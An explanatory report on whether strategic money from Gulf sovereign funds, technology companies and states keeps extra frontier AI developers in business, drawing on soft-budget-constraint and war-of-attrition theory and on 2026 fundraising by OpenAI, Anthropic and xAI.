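# Strategic money in frontier AI: whether sovereign funds, technology giants and state support keep extra competitors in the race, and what that does to safety

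## What does it mean for money not to be bound by returns?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose models at or near the best available capability, and they are close enough to one another that the leaders respond to each other's progress. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Training these models usually costs more than a developer earns from sales, so most developers depend on outside money. Some of it comes from funders who want something besides a profit: sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that states own) in the Gulf, Chinese state funds, governments that want a domestic producer, and technology companies spending the earnings of their other businesses. If that money keeps developers in business that ordinary investors would have let fail, more companies end up racing to build powerful systems, and each may feel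 less able to slow down for safety. Economists worked out much of the theory needed to think about this before the AI industry existed, while studying socialist factories and the banks that kept lending to them.

### Why the money has to come first

A developer has to rent or buy chips, hire researchers, run experiments and finish the training run before it has a model to sell. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI broke down the cost of developing models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–67% of the spending, research staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Training costs have risen faster lately, at 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI figures updated in November 2026.

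When each model costs several times as much as the last, even a profitable model can earn too little to pay for the next one. Suppose a developer spends $1bn on a model and earns $2bn from it. If the next model, a year later, costs $3.5bn, the developer has to raise the other $1.5bn from other sources, and the gap widens the following year if the pattern continues. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year.

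OpenAI shows how far an AI company's spending can exceed its income. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reported on 2 December that the company expects to burn $45bn in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, on revenue of $35bn. It expects to burn another $40bn in 2027 even if revenue triples. A company presentation from July projected free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) of minus $278bn for 2026 to 2030. Somebody has to cover that shortfall, and how long they keep doing so depends on why they are providing the money.

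### Price, conditions and refusal

Return-seeking capital is money that its owner withdraws when the expected financial return falls below what similarly risky investments pay elsewhere. Market discipline is the pressure these owners put on a company by charging more for their money, attaching conditions to it or withholding it.

Price restrains a developer through the share of the company that existing owners must give up to raise money. In early December 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise $20bn at a valuation of $1.25tn, which would mean giving up about 1.6% of the company. If investors thought it worth half as much, raising the same $20bn would take about 3.2%, and the existing owners would have more reason to ask whether the spending was worth it. Lenders apply the same pressure through interest rates, and OpenAI, which has no credit rating from the major agencies, finds borrowing expensive.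 Investors also compare developers. Anthropic's operating loss in the latest quarter was $567m, against about $13.5bn at OpenAI, and in November Anthropic raised more than $100bn by listing on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5tn. According to Dina, an investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

Attaching conditions to promised money gives a funder a second chance to say no before handing it over. When Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50bn in OpenAI, OpenAI announced that $15bn would come at the start and the other $35bn "when certain conditions are met". *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon had paid the full amount by August, for a stake of about 5%.

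Refusal is the harshest of these pressures, though investors seldom refuse outright. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, described a slower kind of refusal, in which backers doubted OpenAI's worth and the company lowered both its fundraising target and its asking valuation because too few investors were interested. Even if the round closes in full, $20bn covers only half the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027.

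### A test for strategic capital

Strategic capital is money that a funder supplies at least partly for aims other than financial return, such as national influence, technological independence or the protection of another business. The test is whether the funder would still pay if the expected financial return were below the market rate.

"Financial return" here has to mean the return on the stake itself, or the test gives the wrong answer for technology companies. As part of the February deal, OpenAI committed to using two gigawatts of computing capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Lee describes the investment as Amazon trading capital for computing demand and cloud growth. Amazon could therefore accept a poor return on its OpenAI shares and still profit overall if its cloud business made up the difference. A state fund that pays for national influence has no such business income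 to offset a poor return, but it too would be accepting that return for a benefit outside the stake.

Showing that a funder has a strategic aim is much easier than showing that the aim made it invest, because a funder can hold such an aim for years without giving up any returns for it. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110bn of new investment: $50bn from Amazon, $30bn from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30bn from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to OpenAI, so both had an obvious reason to want it to grow. But the deal valued OpenAI at $730bn before the new money, and nine months later the company was seeking a valuation of $1.25tn, so an investor who cared only about returns might well have made the same bet.

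### A $10bn model

Suppose a model costs $10bn to train and has a 20% chance of earning $40bn, but otherwise earns nothing. All sums are discounted to today at the market rate of return, so an investor who expects $10bn back for $10bn earns exactly that rate. The expected revenue is 0.2 × $40bn, or $8bn, which is less than the cost, so an ordinary investor declines.

Now suppose a government values having the capability at home at $3bn. Adding that to the expected financial return of $8bn gives $11bn, which exceeds the $10bn cost, so the government pays. It expects to lose $2bn financially, which is in effect the price of the capability.

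In general, a funder pays when *pR* + *S* is at least *I*, where *p* is the chance of success, *R* the revenue from success, *S* the strategic benefit and *I* the outlay. With these numbers, the ordinary investor needs a success chance of at least 25%, while the government needs only 17.5%. Strategic money saves developers whose chances fall between those two figures. Below 17.5% the government won't pay either, so "not bound by returns" is a slight exaggeration. Returns still constrain the funder, but less so the more it values the strategic benefit.

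The example assumes that the government gets its $3bn of strategic value whether or not the model sells, perhaps because the trained staff and data centres stay in the country. If the government only values having a successful model, it must value success at $15bn for the expected benefit to be the same, since the chance of success is one in five.

### Patience, appetite for risk and optimism

Three other traits can make a funder look indifferent to returns when it isn't.

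A patient investor will wait ten years for money that a venture fund needs back sooner, but still wants a market return. If the market pays 10% a year, $10bn grows to about $26bn in a decade, so a patient investor who expects the same $10bn to become only $15bn at an AI developer will invest elsewhere.

Tolerating more risk similarly requires no motive beyond profit. If the model's chance of success were 30% instead, the expected revenue would be $12bn for an outlay of $10bn, but the investor would still have a 70% chance of losing the whole outlay. A fund that could not survive that loss may turn the investment down, while a very large fund that holds many such bets can take it and expect to gain $2bn.

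Over-optimism is harder to distinguish from a strategic motive. If the true chance is 20% and an investor believes it is 30%, the investor pays, just as the government does. When bad news arrives, the optimist lowers the estimate and leaves, while the government stays as long as the expected shortfall is under $3bn. Booms are therefore poor evidence about motives, because both kinds of investor are paying. A round that many investors have hesitated over, like OpenAI's in December 2026, is more informative. An investor who pays a price that others have refused either thinks better of the company than they do or is getting some benefit that they are not.

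Strictly speaking, only the strategic benefit makes funding less dependent on returns. In practice, one funder may have all four traits, and managers of a large company with spare cash may also invest it in growth that shareholders would not have chosen.

### The soft budget constraint

An older idea, the soft budget constraint, concerns the company that receives the money rather than the funder's motives. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed it to explain socialist firms, which could lose money year after year with no fear of bankruptcy. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, wrote that a firm's budget constraint softens when the strict link between its spending and its earnings loosens because another institution, typically a "paternalistic State", will pay the excess. This help can come as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The firm then responds less to prices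 and grows less efficient.

Kornai measured the softness of a budget constraint by how likely the firm itself thinks a rescue is, so the expectation of a rescue can change how a company behaves even if none ever takes place. Strategic capital therefore doesn't always come with a soft budget. If a government makes one strategic investment and convinces everyone that there will be no more, the developer still faces a hard constraint. A developer's budget can also be soft when its investor wants only profit, if the developer believes that this investor will always find it worthwhile to put in a bit more.

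Officials may keep funding a firm for personal reasons. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that bureaucrats who oversee a failing state-owned firm prefer to keep it afloat and gamble on a recovery, because selling it would mean admitting their own failure. This gives the firm an advantage over its private competitors. Soft budget constraints can also arise without a state. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, reviewed the concept's use in socialist, transitional and market economies and compared it with other problems of commitment over time. In all these cases, a funder would be better off if it could commit in advance to never mounting a rescue, but it has good reason to mount one when the time comes.

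### Why a profit-seeking lender pays twice

If an investor did fund the $10bn model, the developer might spend all the money without finishing it and ask for another $4bn, which would produce an expected $5bn of revenue. The investor should pay, because the first $10bn is lost either way and the extra $4bn brings an expected profit of $1bn. But nobody would have agreed at the outset to spend $14bn for an expected $5bn.

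Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) formally modeled this situation in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. An entrepreneur asks a bank for one unit of capital. A good project finishes in one period and returns more than one unit. A poor project returns nothing until it has had a second period and a second unit. The entrepreneur knows which kind of project it is, but the bank finds out only after it has spent the first unit. Π is the expected return on a completed poor project, net of the bank's monitoring costs. If Π lies between 1 and 2, the bank gains Π − 1 by refinancing, although the project as a whole loses 2 − Π.

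Refinancing a project already under way is sensible, but the expectation of it does damage earlier, when the entrepreneur decides whether to apply. Suppose the entrepreneur gains private rewards, such as reputation, from finishing even a poor project, but ends up worse off than if they had never started when the bank cuts it off halfway. A believable threat to cut off funding would then keep poor projects away. The bank cannot make that threat believable, because everyone can see that it will gain by paying again.

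Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to spread capital across banks. If two banks have one unit each, the first must persuade the second to fund the rescue. The second bank cannot see how carefully the first has monitored the project, and it will want a share of the proceeds. Because the first bank must share the gain, it monitors less, so the unfinished project is worth less and Π falls. If Π falls below 1, nobody refinances, and entrepreneurs with poor projects stop applying.

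In this model, ready cash matters more than size. Dewatripont and Maskin say that firms in a centralised economy have soft budget constraints because the centre that funds them is too liquid, since it can print money to refinance their projects. Sovereign funds and the largest technology companies cannot print money, but they are closer to that position than most lenders. If the model applies to them, a developer with a few very liquid backers faces a softer constraint than one that depends on thousands of shareholders, even if every backer wants only profit. A strategic aim softens the constraint further. Dewatripont and Maskin find that refinancing happens "even more readily" when the creditor counts wider benefits as well as its own profit. The government in the example would weigh $5bn + $3bn in combined profit and wider benefits against the extra $4bn, and would keep paying until the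 cost of finishing reached $8bn.

Deep-pocketed funders can also support good projects that dispersed lenders would reject. Dewatripont and Maskin consider a project that takes two periods and is very profitable, and dispersed lenders tend not to fund it. In their model, the market can settle into a state where small banks fund only quick projects, even though everyone would be better off with large banks and slow, lucrative projects. From the outside, a loss-making AI developer could be either the profitable or the unprofitable kind of slow project, so it may be worth funding even if ordinary investors would have let it fail.

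In AI, sunk costs help explain why a funder finishes a half-trained model or a half-built data centre, but they explain much less about why it would fund the next model. If costs follow Epoch AI's trend, the successor to a $10bn model costs $35bn a year later. Nearly all of that is new money, and having already spent $10bn is a weak reason to spend it. A developer that loses money through several generations of models therefore needs backers who still expect a profit, rightly or wrongly, or who want something other than profit.

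### Who stays in, and at what risk

Strategic money changes who stays in the race only if the funder is marginal, meaning that if it withdrew, a developer would shrink, merge or leave because nobody else would replace the money. A Gulf fund that buys shares a pension fund would have bought at the same price has not added a competitor, whatever its motives. Governments have supported loss-making producers in other industries, so strategic funders could do the same in AI, but this has to be checked for each funder.

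If such money does keep an extra developer in the race, the race does not necessarily become more dangerous. A developer level with the leaders may push them to release models sooner and test them less, but one far behind may not affect their pace. Money that frees a company from rushing out a product could pay for safety work or for a larger training run.

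## How many developers are at the frontier, and what makes one drop out?

Published counts of frontier developers in 2026 run from two to eight. They differ mostly because people draw the line in different places.

### Counting by price

The OECD counts the developers on what its economists call the AI Economic Frontier, meaning those with at least one model that gives the best performance available at its price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer usually keeps its place for only a few months. In mid-2025, five or six developers were taking turns there, according to the OECD's *Developments in artificial intelligence markets* (2025). Many more companies train language models without reaching the frontier. The total rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

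The OECD's frontier includes the best cheap models as well as the best expensive ones, so a developer can be on it without having a very capable model. The eight developers on it are therefore not all contenders to build the world's strongest system.

Which developers count as being on the frontier also depends on how price is measured. The OECD uses the price per token, the fragment of a word by which developers bill their customers, but some models need far more tokens than others to do the same job. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) instead compares the cost of finishing a task. It found four developers on the frontier in September: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Z.AI. By mid-November Z.AI had dropped out, leaving three. Google was not on the frontier, although it had one of the three most capable models in the world. Meta was, because some of its models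 are very cheap for what they can do.

### Counting by capability

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which excludes price and combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November, ranks developers by their best model, with Anthropic first at 65 points, OpenAI second at 62 and Google third at 60. A cut-off three points below the leader gives two frontier developers, and a cut-off five points below gives three. Counting five developers requires lowering the cut-off to 44 points, which adds Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

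The count also changes quickly. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models scoring above 50 on the version of the index then in use. Six weeks later, six developers did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The newcomers were Moonshot, Z.AI, Meta and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk formed by merging his AI developer xAI into his rocket company. Artificial Analysis called this unusual because one or two developers at a time had led for most of the period since late 2022.

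Some of that crowding came from tests that were too easy. When Artificial Analysis introduced harder ones in October, the gap between the leader and Moonshot's best model widened from 3 points to 12, though Moonshot's model had not got any worse. An index makes strong models look closer together than they are if most of them can answer most of the questions, so some of the six developers counted at the frontier in July were probably further behind than they seemed.

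Other tests rank developers differently. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which rates documents and other work that models produce for office tasks, the best models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot are too close to separate, at 1866, 1857 and 1856 with margins of error of about 26. Evaluators also disagree about which model leads. In September, Artificial Analysis rated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra equal, while Epoch AI's capability index put Astra two points ahead. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee attributed the difference to the kind of task, with Astra stronger at mathematics and Fable at software.

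### Frontier developers and followers

A follower trains its own models but, unlike a frontier developer, doesn't set the leaders' pace. No index directly measures whether a developer sets that pace. Its lag in months is probably a better guide than its gap in index points, because a leader deciding whether to delay a release for more testing would want to know how soon a rival could overtake it.

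By that measure, most Chinese developers have been followers. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by less. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in 2026.

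A company can also drop out of the frontier and return. Google ranked seventh among developers on Artificial Analysis' list in early September, behind Moonshot and Z.AI, and third in mid-November. Its parent, Alphabet, could pay for a bad few months out of other earnings. A start-up in seventh place might not have found the money to try again. This may be the simplest way that funding affects the number of developers at the frontier, because a place there lasts for months and a developer that loses it has to stay solvent until it can return.

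As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are frontier developers by any reasonable capability cut-off. Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot are close and may qualify with one good model. DeepSeek, Z.AI and the many developers below them are followers for now, though Z.AI was one of the six in July.

### How developers have left

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest developers of 2023, are all still at the frontier. The developers that have dropped out were in the group behind them, and few of their exits looked like ordinary business failures.

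Of the developers that dropped out, Inflection AI came closest to the frontier. In June 2023 it raised $1.3bn from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and in March 2024 it released a model that it described as nearly equal to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650m, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. The remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

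In June 2024, Amazon did much the same with Adept, a start-up building AI agents. It hired the chief executive and much of the team, and licensed the technology. Adept had raised over $400m, including from Microsoft and Nvidia. It said that continuing to build its own general models would have meant devoting a lot of attention to fundraising.

Two months later Google reportedly paid $2.7bn to license the technology of Character.AI, whose customers talk to invented characters, and rehired its two founders. Character.AI's main backer was a venture capital firm. After the deal the company relied more on models that others had trained, so it had largely left model development two years before it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. By then it was a companion service facing lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid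 of just over $32m.

Large technology companies ended model-building at all three start-ups by hiring their staff and buying licences. Strategic investors had backed at least two of the three, but neither of those two stayed independent. Strategic aims can lead a company to absorb a competitor as well as to support one. Microsoft, for example, wanted strong AI researchers working on its own products, and it had less reason to keep paying for Inflection once it could employ them directly.

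Developers have left or changed in other ways too. The data company Databricks bought MosaicML outright for $1.3bn in 2023. Germany's Aleph Alpha changed its business, and several Chinese start-ups stopped training large models of their own. xAI had heavy losses, but its merger with SpaceX in early 2026 gave it access to a larger business's money, and it went on competing, unlike Inflection after its deal with Microsoft.

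These cases don't show what would have happened without a buyer. Adept's explanation suggests that investors seeking returns were becoming harder to persuade, but a founder with a generous offer from Amazon may also prefer to stop fundraising. At most, the cases show that a developer can drop out of the race without any investor refusing it money.

### Could OpenAI and Anthropic live on ordinary money?

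OpenAI and Anthropic are the leading independent developers, in that neither belongs to a larger company that could pay its bills. Both have taken billions from technology companies that also sell them computing. At the end of 2026, they seem to differ in whether they still need that kind of money.

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6bn in 2025 and $11.5bn in a single quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It rose another 46% in the third quarter, to $16.8bn, according to Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026). Its headline loss was $80.7bn in the first half of the year, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), and about $23bn in the third quarter. But almost $22bn of the third-quarter loss was a non-cash accounting charge. The operating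 loss, which excludes such items, was only about 3% of revenue.

Anthropic raised at least $81bn when it listed on Nasdaq in November, though reports differ on the exact sum. Investors in a public offering mostly buy for the return, so the listing is good evidence that Anthropic can now raise money on ordinary terms. But it relied partly on strategic money to get there. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, points out that the company covered much of its computing costs by selling stakes to suppliers such as Amazon and Alphabet.

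Anthropic's new shareholders have also taken on its promise to spend roughly $900bn, mostly on data centres and computing. About half is due before the end of 2030, which works out at more than $100bn a year. Anthropic's sales are currently running at about $67bn a year, and it has some $200bn in the bank. It can pay if revenue keeps growing at anything like its recent pace, but if growth stopped now, the cash would last a few years.

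OpenAI's growth may already have stopped. Its revenue rose from $3.7bn in 2024 to $13.07bn in 2025 (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*), when it spent $34bn (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Revenue reached $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, about 50% more than in the second (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), but the operating loss also grew, from $10.1bn to $10.9bn (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Those losses are adjusted figures that leave out some costs, and other reports put the third-quarter loss at $13.5bn. At the end of November, annualised revenue was about $50bn, no higher than two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs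 Growth*).

OpenAI has delayed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reported that the company had raised about $11bn from investors of the $20bn it is seeking. At this year's rate of cash burn, $11bn would last about three months. OpenAI also has $750bn of computing commitments through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

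Return-seeking investors have been hesitating to buy into OpenAI at the current asking price, but that doesn't mean they are about to let it fail. If they would buy at half that price, OpenAI could cover all the cash it expects to burn in 2027 by selling a stake of about 6%, though existing shareholders would hate it. If investors refused even then, OpenAI could cut its training budget and run on lower spending, supported by $50bn of annual sales. It would survive as a company but might still leave the frontier. So OpenAI could probably survive without strategic money, but that money may well affect whether it can afford to train at the same scale as Anthropic and Google.

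### Waiting for the other side to quit

A developer may accept years of losses because it hopes its rivals will give up first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1974 to explain how long two animals will keep up a contest, and economists later applied it to companies in shrinking or overcrowded markets.

Suppose two developers each lose $1bn a month while both stay in the race. If one quits, it stops losing money and the one left gets a business worth $20bn. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both follow the same strategy and neither can gain by changing it, each developer quits at a random time. A fixed plan, such as quitting after six months, would fail because a rival that knew the plan would wait for the developer to quit, and the developer would do better to quit at once and save $6bn.

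Each developer quits at the rate that makes waiting just worthwhile for its rival. Waiting another month costs a developer $1bn and brings $20bn if the rival quits in that month, so the cost equals the expected gain when the rival has a 5% chance of quitting each month. If the chance were higher, the developer would certainly stay, and if it were lower, it would leave now. Either developer can end the contest by quitting, so the contest ends at a combined rate of 10% a month and lasts 10 months on average. In that time the two lose $20bn between them, as much as the prize is worth.

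If backers cover half of both developers' losses, each developer pays only $0.5bn a month. A 2.5% chance each month that its rival will quit is then enough to keep it in, and the contest lasts 20 months on average. Total losses double to $40bn. The backers' $20bn only lengthens the contest and leaves the developers no better off, because each still spends an average of $10bn of its own money on an even chance of winning $20bn.

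If only one developer has backing and both continue to quit at random, the supported developer still quits at a rate of 5% a month, but the unsupported one now quits at only 2.5%, which is just enough to make its rival willing to stay. The supported developer therefore loses two times in three. Few people would expect this of real companies, which is a reason to distrust the random-quitting equilibrium when one side is visibly richer. The same game has other equilibria, in which one developer leaves immediately because it expects the other to stay for good.

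A backer that everyone knows will never quit makes that outcome certain. Strategic money then removes a competitor, because the rival leaves at once rather than spend $1bn a month on a prize it cannot win.

The commitment doesn't have to be certain, as long as only one side might have it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the backer will never give up. After a long enough wait, only a committed backer would still be there, so the rival plans to quit by some final date. Knowing this, an uncommitted backer will hold on through the last stretch to collect the prize. The rival then gains nothing by staying for that stretch, so it plans to quit earlier. The same reasoning applies to each new date, all the way back to the start. If both sides might have a committed backer, this reasoning no longer holds, and each has a reason to stay in the hope that the other will think it is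 committed.

The same calculation applies to the deals for Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. If a developer can collect $5bn for its staff and licences by quitting, winning is worth only $15bn more than leaving. Each developer then quits at a rate of 6.7% a month, and the contest lasts seven and a half months on average. A technology company therefore shortens the contest if it offers to hire the staff of developers that quit, and prolongs it if it covers developers' losses while they compete.

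Alphabet comes close to being a backer that never quits, but it hasn't driven out OpenAI or Anthropic, probably because this market has room for more than one seller. Anthropic took in $16.8bn in a quarter while competing with both OpenAI and Google. A well-funded rival drives a developer out only if the developer can't expect to make money while competing with it.

Developers can also keep competing without strategic money if they expect a large enough payoff. If two developers each lost $3.6bn a month, roughly OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter, and being the only one left were worth $1tn, each would have a less than 0.4% chance of quitting in any given month. The contest would last more than 11 years on average. Long and expensive competition in AI is therefore weak evidence that someone is ignoring returns.

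### When more money means fewer developers

The war of attrition model takes the monthly loss as given. But AI developers choose how much to spend, and each one's spending affects how much the others must spend to keep up. The economist John Sutton studied industries like this in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a company can't recover by leaving. If technology fixes that cost, as it does for the smallest workable factory, a bigger market has room for more companies. If companies can win customers by spending more on research or advertising, the sunk cost is endogenous, meaning that competition determines it. A bigger market may then just lead the same few companies to spend more.

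In a simplified example, customers pay developers $90bn a year, after the cost of running the models, and a developer that spends 10% more than a rival on training sells about 15% more. (Formally, each developer's sales are proportional to its training spending raised to the power 1.5.) Competition drives three developers to spend $30bn each on training, which equals what each takes in, so they break even. Four would each spend about $25bn and take in $22.5bn, so one would eventually have to drop out. If the market doubles to $180bn, three developers spend $60bn each, and there is still no room for a fourth.

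A strategic funder willing to lose nearly $3bn a year can keep the fourth developer in this market. But then the other three also lose nearly $3bn a year each, and if they depend on return-seeking money, one of them leaves. That returns the market to three developers, including the one the strategic funder supports. To raise the number permanently, strategic funders would have to support all four, or at least be ready to cover the losses of whichever one would otherwise leave. If a funder pays for more training than its developer would have chosen, the others have to match it or lose customers.

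Spending in AI has risen as Sutton's argument suggests. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown by about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations had grown by 23% a year. Much of this capital expenditure pays for serving customers, so the 70% figure overstates the growth in what a developer needs for training alone.

However, the number of developers rose along with the spending, by the OECD's count, and Artificial Analysis (2026) saw no consolidation in 2025. This may be because catching up costs much less than leading. The OECD says open-source models have lowered the cost of entry, and a developer content to be several months behind can learn from what the leaders have already done. Sutton's argument would then apply mainly at the top, which fits an industry with 47 developers and only two or three close to the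 highest scores.

The other explanation is that there are more developers than the market can support, and funders are covering their losses. Sutton's limit applies to companies that must eventually break even, and OpenAI, for example, is far from doing so. If strategic funders withdrew, the number of developers would barely change if cheap imitation explains most of the growth, but it would fall if their money does. The size of the fall would depend on which developers had no other source of funding.

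## Do Gulf sovereign funds keep developers in the race?

Gulf investors own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In most of the funding rounds they joined, many other investors also bought shares. The most likely exception is OpenAI's round in autumn 2026, where investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were reportedly the largest backers while others objected to the price.

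### The funds and who controls them

The UAE's main investor in AI developers is MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and wants it to manage more than $100bn, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign fund with $385bn, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026).

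MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024 as part of a $6.6bn funding round that valued the company at $157bn. By June 2026 it also owned stakes in Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), backed xAI in December 2024 and Anthropic in February 2026. It also joined Anthropic's next round in May, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, although Anthropic didn't name QIA in its announcement.

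Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) backs the AI company Humain. Hancock (2026) reported in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* that Humain put $3bn into xAI's $20bn round in February 2026. Those shares became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. PIF has also talked to OpenAI about a $40bn financing led by SoftBank, as Muppidi described in *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors*. But the only Saudi holding that Semafor mentioned in June 2026 was Humain's stake in xAI.

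Humain's $3bn investment is unusual because the amount is public. For most of the other stakes, the investors and developers have published the size of the funding round but not how much each Gulf fund paid.

### Rounds that would have filled anyway

Anthropic raised $30bn in February 2026 at a valuation of $380bn. The investment firm Coatue and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, led the round. Anthropic (2026) named MGX as one of five co-leaders and QIA as one of 30 other significant investors. In May, Anthropic raised another $65bn at a valuation of $965bn. MGX did not lead or co-lead that round, and Anthropic (2026) listed it among 18 significant investors, below ten firms with larger roles.

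Suppose, generously, that MGX and QIA supplied a third of both rounds, or about $32bn. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141bn in total and still had $131bn of it when it filed to go public in October. Without the Gulf money, it would have had about $100bn. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417bn of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the same filing, but those payments fall due over years, and Anthropic could probably have replaced the $32bn in the meantime. Investors in May paid more than twice as much per share as MGX had paid in February, which suggests that Anthropic had more willing investors than it needed.

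xAI relied more on the Gulf. Humain alone supplied 15% of its $20bn round, and MGX took part as well. If Humain had stayed out, though, xAI could still have raised up to $17bn, and within weeks it had merged with a company that could support it. Its round of December 2024 is harder to judge. QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and the Saudi prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding all invested, at a time when xAI was less than two years old and had no larger company behind it. If Gulf money ever made the difference between xAI surviving and not, it was probably then, but without the sums nobody outside can tell.

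OpenAI's fundraising in early 2026 is closer to a real test, because the company sought Gulf money and then raised most of what it needed elsewhere. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in the UAE seeking sovereign money for a round of up to $50bn, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Pursues $50B Investment From Middle East* (2026). In February OpenAI announced $110bn from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. MGX joined only at the end, as one of five firms leading the last $10bn or so, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). If MGX had refused, OpenAI would have lost at most a twelfth of the money.

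However, two of the three companies whose money made Gulf funding unnecessary sell computing to OpenAI, so they also had strategic reasons to invest. If Amazon would step in when Abu Dhabi withdrew, and the other way round, then neither is marginal by itself, but OpenAI might still depend on the two together. Testing funders one at a time, as here, can therefore make strategic money look less important than it is.

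### OpenAI's autumn round

The round began in September 2026, when investors approached OpenAI. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over*, took these to be the UAE investors, but 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the same CNBC story, mentions only "investors". OpenAI hoped to raise up to $30bn at a valuation of $1.4tn or $1.5tn, depending on the report.

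By late October OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25tn because some investors thought the price too high, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. A week later it was aiming to raise $20bn, and EconoTimes expected the first instalment to fall short of even that, in *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026). OpenAI received the first $11bn on 6 November, with MGX and SoftBank among the investors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

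The UAE's share of the $11bn isn't public. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者* that a UAE group including MGX would be the largest investor and had promised billions of dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing several hundred million. If those sums held, SoftBank and Coatue supplied less than $2bn between them, leaving at least $9bn from the UAE group and other backers. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, mentions Microsoft as a possible backer. The UAE's share could therefore be anything from a few billion dollars to most of the money.

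Even if it was $9bn, OpenAI probably didn't need it to stay in business. It had secured $122bn of commitments in March, which Wheatley says people then assumed would last until it went public. If its March backers pay everything they promised, OpenAI can cover the $85bn it expects to burn in 2026 and 2027 and have $37bn left, without the autumn round. Some of the commitments may still be unpaid or conditional, so the margin could be much smaller.

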